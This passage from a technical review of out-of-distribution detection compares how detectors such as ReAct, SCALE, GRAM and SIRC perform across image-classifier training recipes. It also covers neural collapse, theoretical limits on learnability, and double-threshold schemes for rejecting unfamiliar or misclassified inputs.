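Krumpl and colleagues describe AUROC as rising and then falling as accuracy increases. Up to the original recipe's accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38. Above it, the correlation is −0.08, too close to zero to be a steady decline. The four networks between 77.3% and 77.7% in the table are almost equally accurate, yet their AUROCs differ by up to 10.7 points, so AUROC depends on how a recipe gains its accuracy.

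The rise comes mostly from the adversarially trained networks. Within each of the other large groups, accuracy and AUROC had no significant correlation. Low accuracy doesn't always mean poor detection. A network trained only on restyled images was 60.22% accurate and had an AUROC of 84.65%, which was about five points higher than the AUROC of an adversarially trained network with 62.86% accuracy.

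Each recipe was used to train only one network, so some of these differences could come from the random seed. One of the "adversarial" networks allows a rough check, because it was trained with alterations of size zero and is therefore an ordinary network. Its average AUROC over the 21 detectors was 88.90%, which is 0.17 points from the original network's. Chance therefore seems to have little effect on the average, though it could affect a single detector much more.

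### ReAct under four recipes

The training recipe can overturn a ranking of detectors, as it does with ReAct, which caps large activations. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports ReAct's results under four recipes, with iNaturalist photographs as the outliers. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and splits the label accordingly. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with other techniques, including label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 100%. The last two columns describe the penultimate-layer activations on ImageNet test images, relative to those under TorchVision 2.

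| Recipe | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct | Variance of activations | Share of activations near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62% | 16.75% | 4.20 | 0.01 |
| MixUp | 57.70% | 40.46% | 2.39 | 0.01 |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% | 1.34 | 0.07 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy rises with each row down the table, while both detectors get worse. ReAct beats the maximum logit by 14 points with the original recipe but loses to it by 11 points with TorchVision 2.

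ReAct caps activations at a percentile, so the cap shrinks along with them, and smaller activations alone would not make it ineffective. But the training recipes also change the pattern of strong activations that ReAct relies on, and Krumpl and colleagues found a larger change with TorchVision 2 than with MixUp. Blending images seems to do less harm when the network also trains on ordinary ones. With RegMixup, which uses both, the detectors' average AUROC was 88.14%, four points higher than with MixUp.

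This probably explains an odd result on NINCO, where ReAct accepted 97.4% of the outliers with a ResNet-50 that was 80.4% accurate. Only three of the 56 networks in this study exceed 80% accuracy, and all three use newer combined training recipes. Training differences could also explain ASH's conflicting results on CIFAR-10, although this study tested only ImageNet classifiers.

### How much depends on the pairing

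The authors used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of outlier | 34.2% |
| Pairing of recipe and detector | 21.1% |
| Recipe alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Other combinations and unexplained variation | 28.0% |

The detector's share reflects how well it does on average over all the recipes. The pairing's share reflects how much better or worse a detector does with a recipe than the detector's average and the recipe's average would predict. For example, ReAct's FPR95 averaged over the original recipe and TorchVision 2 is 52.7%, and the maximum logit's is 54.1%. These averages differ by only 1.4 points because the detectors differ by 14 points with one recipe and by 11 points in the opposite direction with the other.

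A single ranking of detectors is useful for other networks only to the extent that it reflects the 7.1%. Most detectors do poorly on near-OOD images whatever the training recipe, and when the authors left those images out, the pairing's share rose to about a third. The exact shares depend on the sample of networks, though, and over a quarter of these networks were trained adversarially.

### Which detectors hold up

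SCALE, which multiplies activations by a factor computed for each image, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. GRAM, which records how strongly pairs of features occur together in several layers and checks whether a new image fits that record, had an average rank of 6.54. Based on the published confidence intervals, the standard deviation of the rank across the networks was about four places for SCALE and about two and a half for GRAM.

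SCALE's lead partly reflects the choice of networks. Half of the 56 networks, counting the original, have an average AUROC within two points of the original's, so a detector that suits the original training recipe has an advantage. SCALE, ASH, ReAct, DICE and GradNorm (a score computed from gradients) all did best or nearly best on that recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the detectors' developers had fitted them to it.

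GRAM fell by an average of only 1.7% from its result on the original network. fDBD fell by 2.2%. It divides an image's average distance from the boundaries between classes by its distance from the average training image:

fDBD = average distance to the class boundaries / distance to the training average

If a training recipe halves all the activations, both distances roughly halve and the ratio stays about the same. For networks trained with strong regularisation (techniques such as MixUp that keep a network from fitting its training images too closely), the authors recommend GRAM, KNN or relative Mahalanobis. In a small test on four vision transformers, these methods also held up fairly well, while methods that edit activations did much worse, partly because of negative activations, as described earlier.

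### Neural collapse

In the 2026 revision of their comparison, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use a property of the network, neural collapse, to try to predict which detectors will suit it. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported this pattern in 2020. Late in training, the penultimate activations of each class's training images gather around the class average. The class averages spread out evenly around the overall average, and the weights for each class point in the same direction as its average. The classifier then in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

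With n classes and complete collapse, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, is

cosine = −1/(n − 1)

For beagle, foxhound and tractor this is −1/2, so the three averages point 120° apart.

Collapse matters for detectors such as CTM (class typical matching), whose score is the cosine between an image's activations and the closest class's weights. Under complete collapse, a familiar image's activations point in the same direction as its class's weights, so it scores 1. An outlier halfway between two of the three classes is 60° from each and scores 0.5. If the weights pointed 40° away from the class averages, the familiar image would score only 0.77, and an outlier in the direction of the weights would score 1.

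Real networks collapse to different degrees. The study uses eight measures of collapse, two of which appear below with values from an earlier version of the paper. Mismatch is 0 when the weights and class averages line up perfectly and 2 when they are unrelated. Spread compares variation within classes with variation between them. The VGG-13, a convolutional network, was trained from scratch, while the vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the data set in question.

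| Familiar data | Mismatch, VGG-13 | Mismatch, transformer | Spread, VGG-13 | Spread, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.002 | 0.037 |

CTM did particularly well on the VGG-13 trained on Tiny ImageNet, where collapse within classes is strongest. On the transformers, most of the best detectors were the reconstruction scores mentioned earlier, which don't require the weights to match the class averages. However, the VGG-13 and the transformers differ in both design and pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference changed the ranking. The transformers' pretraining data may also have included some of the "unfamiliar" classes.

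### Grading the shifts and testing the ranks

The authors group the outlier sets using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. They compare each set with the familiar images by four distances between CLIP's representations. Two distances treat each set as a whole, and two measure how close the outliers are to the known classes' images or names. A clustering program then sorts the sets into near, mid and far. House numbers are mid for the CIFAR data sets but far for Tiny ImageNet, whereas in OpenOOD they are far for both CIFAR sets.

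The authors rank detectors by AURC and AUGRC in many separate conditions. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would allow, and pairwise tests then find groups in which no two detectors differ significantly. One example covers misclassification detection on CIFAR-10, with three training methods and five runs of each. GEN, a score based on entropy, had the best average rank, but a table that named only the winner would hide its statistical tie with the networks' learned confidence outputs. Those outputs were also tied with MSP, although GEN and MSP differed significantly.

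These tests count AURC and AUGRC as separate conditions, although both are computed from the same predictions, so there seems to be more evidence than there is. The tests also make many pairwise comparisons without correcting for the number of comparisons. With a correction, the reported leaders remain in the top groups, but other detectors may join them.

### Predicting a shortlist from the training data

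Networks with similar collapse measures also tended to have similar detector rankings. The two kinds of similarity had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training method, and an association remained after the authors controlled for the networks' performance on familiar data. This fits the finding that accuracy alone does not determine which detectors work.

They then trained one simple predictor per detector to estimate, from the eight measures, whether it would be among the leaders. The predictors learned from VGG-13 networks and produced a shortlist for each ResNet-18 without using any outliers for that network. The authors scored a shortlist by its regret:

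regret = AUGRC of the best detector on the shortlist − AUGRC of the best detector overall

Mean regret was 55% to 80% lower than for the best single detector used everywhere.

That comparison favours the shortlist, because its regret counts only its best detector, and an engineer without outliers would not know which one that is. A shortlist of every detector would have zero regret but would not help the engineer choose. The method also rescales the measures using the average for each network design, so someone with only one network of a new design has no other networks to average over. The transfer test, which covers two convolutional designs, shows that collapse measures carry useful information about detectors, but not yet that they can be used to choose one.

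### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies find that no detector is best for every network, and their results favour softmax scores for finding errors. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, the softmax score MSP separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for KNN and 50.0% for GRAM, which is no better than guessing.

The two studies differ on near-OOD images. Logit scores did best on these images with Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's convolutional networks, while Krumpl and colleagues ranked several scores based on the classifier's output low overall. Part of the disagreement may arise because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left out misclassified familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues' figures show how much this can matter, although they cover all kinds of outlier, not just near-OOD images. The figures are AUROCs, in percent, for distinguishing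 outliers from two groups of familiar images.

| Detector | Correctly classified images | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 |

MSP ranks first if the test includes only correctly classified images. If the test includes all the familiar images and a quarter of them are misclassified, MSP ranks last, with an AUROC of about 85%.

The studies also disagree about how well distance-based scores work on transformers. Krumpl and colleagues found them fairly robust on transformers trained only on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class averages and boundaries were less competitive on transformers fine-tuned for smaller data sets. The two groups tested different detectors and different kinds of training, so both findings may be right.

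### What a sound comparison would vary

A table made with one checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained network) supports claims only about that checkpoint. ReAct's 14-point lead on the original ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead on a ResNet-50 trained with TorchVision 2. The same limit applies to OpenOOD's ImageNet rankings.

A broader comparison would include several recipes for each design, including at least one with MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing, and would run each recipe with several random seeds. Krumpl and colleagues tried a wide range of recipes but used one network for each, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated their training runs but tried only three training methods. Researchers would also need to retune each detector for every recipe, using outliers separate from the test set, since a percentile that suits one set of activations may not suit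 another.

Researchers should identify each checkpoint, give its accuracy, and list every detector's score for each training recipe and kind of outlier. An average rank alone would put SCALE first without showing which networks it works well on. An engineer who has already chosen a network needs only the results for similar recipes, or a new test of the detectors on that network.

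## Whether a classifier's features can reveal unfamiliar inputs

A post-hoc detector can use only the information that the trained classifier has kept. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that this is often too little to tell whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier learns what separates its classes from one another, so one trained on cars and trucks has no reason to learn what separates both from dogs. It may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares the features it uses to recognise trucks.

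Scores computed from the logits, such as MSP and the energy score, measure how strongly the classifier favours its answer. Distance scores measure how far an image's penultimate activations (its features) lie from those of the training images. Li and colleagues' central claim is that neither quantity measures whether an input is unfamiliar.

### An outlier that leaves the logits unchanged

Suppose a classifier sorts animals into dogs and cats using two numbers. The first, x₁, is positive for long snouts and negative for short ones. The second, x₂, measures how metallic the surface is and is 0 for every living animal. The snout is enough to tell the classes apart, so the classifier learns the logits x₁ for "dog" and −x₁ for "cat". The outliers are metal toy animals, whose snouts vary exactly as those of living animals do.

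| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Logits (dog, cat) | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living dog | 2 | 0 | 2, −2 | 98.2% | 2.02 |
| Living cat | −1 | 0 | −1, 1 | 88.1% | 1.13 |
| Toy dog | 2 | 5 | 2, −2 | 98.2% | 2.02 |
| Toy cat | −1 | 5 | −1, 1 | 88.1% | 1.13 |

Comparing each living animal with each toy gives one pair in the right order, one in the wrong order and two ties, so AUROC is 50%. Any other score computed from these logits also has an AUROC of 50%, even if it is tuned with thousands of labelled toys. The logits depend only on x₁, which has the same distribution in both groups, so a random living animal is as likely to score below a random toy as above it.

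A detector that checks x₂ would separate the groups perfectly, but only if x₂ is still present in the penultimate layer. If the network has discarded x₂ by then, distance scores fail for the same reason as logit scores.

### Overlapping and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues closely matched this example with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and used dogs as outliers. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

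A network with only three classes needs few features, so Li and colleagues also tested four ImageNet classifiers. The hardest outliers came from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024), a set of ImageNet-21K images chosen not to overlap in meaning with the 1,000 known classes. For each classifier and outlier set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of familiar and unfamiliar images. On the harder outliers, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups in new images. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error.

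Features that separate outliers from familiar inputs can still be hard to use. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and outliers differ from familiar inputs in only one feature, whose average is 3 higher. Scoring inputs by their distance from the familiar average along that feature alone gives an AUROC of about 97%. Using the distance across all 100 features lowers the AUROC to about 67%, because the other 99 add random variation.

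To measure this effect, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, to familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept between 32 and 256 directions, whichever number worked best for the Mahalanobis method, and this raised the method's AUROC by over 10 points on average. But on one vision transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist species. Engineers can't choose directions this way unless they know which outliers to expect.

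The oracle can underestimate what the features reveal, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch. Some of the "irreducible" error may therefore be reducible. The oracle can also overestimate how well the features reveal unfamiliar inputs in general. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that a direction in feature space may identify one outlier collection, not unfamiliarity in general, and will still work perfectly on held-out images from that collection. Part of the gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors may therefore come from knowledge of a particular data set that no general detector could have.

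Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap by measuring how a network's features shift when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 tests on seven data sets, a linear classifier trained with labelled outliers reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such labels closed the gap. When résumés were the outliers for a document classifier, the linear classifier reached 99.2%, while the best of three detectors without labels reached 88.8%.

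One of Balachandran's results also shows that a faulty test can make a detector seem fundamentally limited. The detector had an AUROC of only 32.6% when memos served as the outliers, but the network had been trained on memos as one of its classes. After Balachandran retrained the network without them, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

### Uncertain about the label or unfamiliar with the input

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so a good classifier should not assign high confidence to any one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and confirmed that classifiers had much lower confidence on them than on other familiar images. When these were the only familiar images used, logit scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

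Classifiers can also fail in the opposite way, by answering confidently when an image is unfamiliar. A small network trained on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks labelled many dogs "truck", almost as confidently as it labelled real trucks. With ImageNet classifiers, logit scores did no better than guessing at separating the "striped" images in the Textures collection from familiar ones. That evidence is weakened because some of the striped images show zebras, a class in the training data.

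The broader test covered 14 ImageNet classifiers and three outlier sets. MSP's average FPR95 was 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy score and softmax entropy also averaged above 60%.

Li and colleagues report similar failures for BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was trained on text from many genres and was 96.3% accurate on new examples of the same kind. Tests based on logit scores accepted as familiar 95% to 96% of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia text. SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so BART can still classify its pairs correctly, and accepting them is a failure only if the goal is to detect a change in the text's source.

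### Hybrid scores, larger models and epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues then tested several common remedies. (They also found that outlier exposure made classifiers less accurate, as an earlier section describes.)

One remedy is to combine logits and features, either by adding normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores or by using ViM. In tests, both combinations helped some networks detect textures, but neither was consistently better than MSP or Mahalanobis alone on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. If unfamiliar images have the same features as familiar ones, they also have the same logits, so adding the two scores doesn't help tell them apart.

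Larger models trained on more data do better. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP's FPR95 fell from 77.4% with a ResNet-50 to 56.2% with ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained with the DINOv2 method on a huge and varied image collection. Even with this network's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect. Some of the gains from pretraining may come from having seen the test classes. In a survey of 54 models, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for the best networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's outliers.

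Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which version of the model is right, given limited training data. Bayesian methods represent it by keeping a range of plausible weights. Li and colleagues object that this range narrows as the model trains on more familiar data, even though it can still encounter unfamiliar inputs. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier.

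The objection depends on the data eventually determining every weight, which need not happen. In the dog-and-cat example, x₂ is 0 for every training animal, so the data provide no information about its weight. A Bayesian classifier that receives both numbers would stay uncertain about that weight however many living animals it was trained on, so its predictions for a metallic toy would be uncertain. A Bayesian last layer could not produce this uncertainty if an earlier layer had removed x₂.

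### When a better density model detects less

A generative model can estimate an input's density, meaning how likely that input is under the distribution of the familiar data. Li and colleagues show that a more accurate density model can be worse at detecting outliers, even though low density seems a natural sign of one.

In one example, familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and outliers come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, ranks lower numbers as more familiar and reaches 92.1%. It does better only because the outliers are centred above 0. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%.

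Real models behaved similarly. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the measured relationships between features with the assumption that all features vary equally and independently. As they did so, the model's fit to familiar images steadily worsened, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. A diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise, detected iNaturalist species fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

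In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik agree that density alone can fail but defend the likelihood ratio as a principled score. This ratio is an input's density under the familiar data divided by its density under a model of the outliers. In the bell-curve example, it gives the best possible AUROC, 92.1%, for outliers centred on 2. It gives the same AUROC for outliers centred on −2 once the outlier model is changed to match. Choosing the outlier model remains difficult, much like choosing the images for outlier exposure.

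### What no algorithm can learn from familiar data alone

The limits above concern particular networks and scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what any algorithm could learn if it trains only on familiar examples. The algorithm must choose from a fixed set of rules for classifying or rejecting inputs. If a share α of later inputs are outliers, a rule's risk is

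risk = (1 − α) · error on familiar inputs + α · error on outliers

Detection is learnable if an algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule as the number of training examples grows. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and outlier distributions under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if some pair overlaps, provided that one available rule makes no errors on that pair's familiar inputs and another makes none on its outliers. Suppose half of the familiar inputs and half of the outliers fall in a region where the two groups are identical. If α is the share of outliers, accepting everything in the region adds α/2 to the risk, and rejecting everything adds (1 − α)/2. With 10% outliers, the additions are 5% and 45%, so accepting is better. With 90% outliers, they are reversed, so rejecting is better. α can't be estimated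 from familiar training data, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both cases.

AUROC does not depend on α, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar limits for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In the bell-curve example, AUROC is limited because the best ranking for outliers centred on 2 is terrible for outliers centred on −2, and familiar data do not show which to expect.

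Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar inputs and outliers never overlap. The 2022 proof shows this for sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. It also assumes that every input is rejected by at least one rule and that some rule accepts infinitely many inputs. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, and networks of a fixed size generally have one. But any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and familiar examples alone cannot show whether a gap contains more familiar inputs or outliers.

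For the fully connected networks in the paper, detection without overlap is learnable by a large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result offers little reassurance in practice because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of CIFAR's size.

If the familiar data can come from only finitely many distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when the available rules meet a compatibility condition. For each familiar distribution, a single rule must be able to come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on both familiar inputs and every kind of outlier allowed with them. A minimum gap between familiar inputs and outliers also helps, which fits the better results on far-OOD images. Near-OOD images may overlap with familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting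 them is feasible.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of training examples needed depend on the distribution. This made OOD detection learnable in several cases where it had not been under the stricter definition.

| Assumption | Learnable under the relaxed definition | Learnable with a number of examples fixed in advance |
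|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A known minimum gap | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for either group | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and a convex familiar region (one without dents or holes) | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with a density for the familiar data | yes | no |

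If the gap between familiar inputs and outliers is known, a suitable rule is to accept an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. This rule never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows.

These guarantees apply to a post-hoc detector only if the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs remains in the network's features. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, but Li and colleagues' three-class network gave them overlapping features.

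### Features from broader training

One reply is to use features from a network with broader training. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that if a classifier is trained on images from a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs, and keeps only the information it needs to predict the class, it discards everything that identifies the domain. This generalizes the dog-and-cat example, with the domain in place of x₂.

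They tested the idea on data sets including tissue slides, food and playing cards. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over ten of the data sets. The classifier is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on each one.

| Detector | New classes from the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.3 | 87.4 |
| Mahalanobis, classifier's features | 78.4 | 94.4 |
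| KNN, classifier's features | 76.1 | 91.1 |
| KNN, unmodified DINOv2 features | 65.1 | 99.6 |
| DINOv2 filter, then KNN on classifier's features | 75.8 | 99.2 |

The Mahalanobis result shows that real classifiers keep some information about the domain, so the collapse is only partial. The DINOv2 features detect other domains almost perfectly but are poor at detecting new classes within the familiar domain. The filter in the last row uses the DINOv2 features to reject images far from the training data, then applies the classifier's features to the rest. This fixes the problem with other domains but does not help with new classes.

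The advantage of broad pretraining also shrinks after fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a DINOv2 network on each data set, KNN's AUROC on other domains was 91.0%, about the same as with the ResNet-50.

The same team tried to preserve the missing information during training in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026). They took DINOv2's features, removed the directions that separate the classes, and trained the classifier to predict the rest alongside its usual task. On images from other domains, this lowered a ResNet-50's average FPR95 by 11.6 points for the Mahalanobis method and 12.9 points for KNN, while classification accuracy stayed about the same.

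### Success in practice and the cost of a mistake

Detectors can still work on the inputs a particular system receives, despite the impossibility results. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025), ViM performed best of 22 detectors, especially on far-OOD images, which included the bubbles and stray particles that underwater cameras record. Li and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from ViM on ImageNet, so a method can be useful for one task without being a general solution.

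Detection that works well on many outlier sets can still work poorly on another, however. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on a large transformer, EVA02-L, and took the best one for each outlier set. The FPR95 was 65.0% on their unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set, but averaged 21.2% on the other sets.

Another reply is that an unfamiliar input matters only if it leads to a wrong answer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it discards incorrect predictions, the approach FD-Shifts also takes. This answers part of Li and colleagues' criticism, since a monitor need not reject caption-based sentence pairs that BART labels correctly. It does not help with new classes. If the metal toys count as neither dogs nor cats, the classifier is wrong to label a toy dog "dog", but the toy's logits are identical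 to those of a living dog that it labels correctly.

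## Combining a familiarity score with softmax confidence

No score in the earlier sections consistently beat MSP at finding a classifier's errors. But MSP misses outliers that the classifier labels confidently, and a score computed from the penultimate activations might catch some of them. A second score helps only if, among inputs with the same MSP, it tends to be lower for those a detector should reject; otherwise it adds noise to the ranking.

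### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, merged the two scores into one. Their method, SIRC, takes the classifier's doubt, 1 − MSP, and multiplies it by a factor that grows as the image looks less familiar:

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) · [1 + exp(−b(S − a))]

The second score, S, is higher for familiar images. It can be the sum of the absolute activations, or a measure of how little the activations deviate from the directions in which training images vary most. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average of S on familiar images, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation, so SIRC needs no outliers for tuning.

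| MSP | Second score S | SIRC |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | average | −0.0105 |
| 99% | 3 standard deviations below average | −0.020 |
| 99% | 5 standard deviations below average | −0.084 |
| 92% | average | −0.084 |

For ordinary values of S, the factor is close to 1, so images are ranked by MSP alone. An image whose S is five standard deviations below average drops to the rank of a typical image with an MSP of 92%. If MSP is exactly 1, the doubt being multiplied is zero, so the image stays at the top however unfamiliar it is.

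*From Misclassifications to Outliers* tests four versions of SIRC on mixtures of familiar images and outliers. It scores them by AURC (multiplied by 1,000), counting accepted outliers as errors. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, all four improved on MSP, lowering AURC from 202.6 to about 199 with near-OOD images and from 368.1 to between 349.5 and 355.0 with far-OOD images. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, all four did worse than MSP on both kinds of outlier.

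### Two thresholds

The same paper proposes keeping the scores separate and accepting an input only if its familiarity score passes one threshold and its correctness score passes another. Four invented images for the ape-and-bear classifier show why this can help.

| Image | Classifier's answer | Familiarity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bear | "bear", right | 0.9 | 95% |
| Ape | "bear", wrong | 0.8 | 55% |
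| Blurred bear | "bear", right | 0.7 | 80% |
| Meerkat | "ape", wrong | 0.2 | 97% |

Requiring a familiarity of at least 0.7 and an MSP of at least 80% accepts only the two bears, which no threshold on either score alone can do.

The paper grades such systems by two new measures, where DS stands for double scoring. DS-F1 is the highest value of F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches:

precision = correct answers accepted / all inputs accepted

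recall = correct answers accepted / all familiar inputs

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so DS-F1 is 0.8. The best single threshold on either score gives 0.67. Even a perfect detector could not exceed 0.8 here, because the misclassified ape counts against recall whether or not the system accepts it.

DS-AURC averages risk over all levels of coverage. Coverage here means the share of familiar inputs accepted, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are outliers or misclassified. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the lowest risk among them. For the four images, the lowest risks at coverages of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1/3, which average 0.11. The average is 0.44 with MSP alone and 0.28 with familiarity alone.

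The paper motivates these measures with two CIFAR-100 classifiers, one trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and one with CutMix. The CutMix classifier was slightly more accurate and better at detecting MNIST digits, but worse at ranking its own errors. The ordinary classifier scored better on both new measures when the familiarity score was KLM, which compares an image's softmax probabilities with typical ones for each class.

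That conclusion depends on using KLM as the familiarity score. Over all four far-OOD sets, DS-AURC with KLM was 351.1 for ordinary training and 390.8 for CutMix. With KNN, it was 334.7 for ordinary training and 312.5 for CutMix, so CutMix did better. The measures rate a classifier together with two particular scores, so they don't show which classifier is better in general.

### Larger gains on far outliers

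The table gives DS-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, with MSP as the correctness score throughout. Lower is better. Gram is the detector called GRAM earlier.

| Familiarity score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP only) | 202.4 | 367.6 | 241.4 | 98.1 |
| KNN | 197.3 | 334.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |
| Gram | 201.1 | 313.1 | 240.9 | 97.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 201.8 | 355.1 | 226.2 | 77.3 |
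| ReAct | 199.6 | 331.4 | 239.3 | 93.4 |

The best familiarity score in the table lowers DS-AURC by 15% to 21% on far-OOD images but only 3% to 6% on near-OOD ones. The best gain in DS-F1 on near-OOD images is only 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.15 points on ImageNet.

A score can improve MSP without being a good detector on its own. Combined with MSP, Gram gives the lowest figure on CIFAR-100's far-OOD images, but alone it scored 548.6 there, much worse than MSP. Gram is poor at ranking errors on familiar images, and the combination relies on MSP for that. But Gram adds almost nothing on ImageNet, so an engineer would have to know which score to combine with MSP for a given network.

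### Fixing the thresholds beforehand

The comparison behind these gains also favors the combined method, because one of the available threshold pairs sets the familiarity threshold so low that every input passes, leaving only the MSP threshold in effect. The best pair on the test data therefore cannot do worse than the best MSP threshold, as the paper proves for both measures. This would hold even if the second score were random, and some pair would then probably do slightly better than MSP by chance. DS-AURC allows more of these chance gains because it picks a new pair at every level of coverage.

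A deployed system needs thresholds that are set before its inputs arrive. The paper includes one test of thresholds set in advance, with MSP and ReAct as the scores. The team chose the thresholds using CIFAR-100 validation images and CIFAR-10 outliers, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images and MNIST digits. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Rule | Thresholds fixed beforehand | Best thresholds for the test data |
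|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With thresholds fixed beforehand, combining the two scores still helps, but its lead over MSP alone shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.6. The pair's best MSP threshold was 0.927 on the validation data but 0.371 on the test data. ReAct alone with its best test threshold would score 30.3, compared with 26.0 for the pair with fixed thresholds. The test covers only one pair of scores and one far-OOD set, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The near-OOD gains are so small that fixed thresholds might erase them.

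### SURE+

The paper also improves the classifier. Its training recipe, SURE+, simplifies the earlier SURE by dropping its special last layer and the loss that lowers confidence on often-missed images. It keeps RegMixup, adds images blended with textures, and updates the methods for finding flat minima and averaging weights. Unlike OpenMix, it does not train on images labelled as outliers. The table gives accuracy in percent and DS-AURC on CIFAR-100.

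| Training | Accuracy | Near, MSP only | Near, with KNN | Far, MSP only | Far, with KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 202.4 | 197.3 | 367.6 | 334.7 |
| SURE | 80.6 | 199.1 | 182.9 | 393.3 | 339.7 |
| SURE+ | 81.7 | 173.5 | 173.5 | 314.0 | 252.9 |

For near-OOD images, better training lowers DS-AURC by 29 points, and adding KNN doesn't lower it further. For far-OOD images, better training lowers it by 54 points and KNN by another 61. Part of the gain from training comes from higher accuracy.

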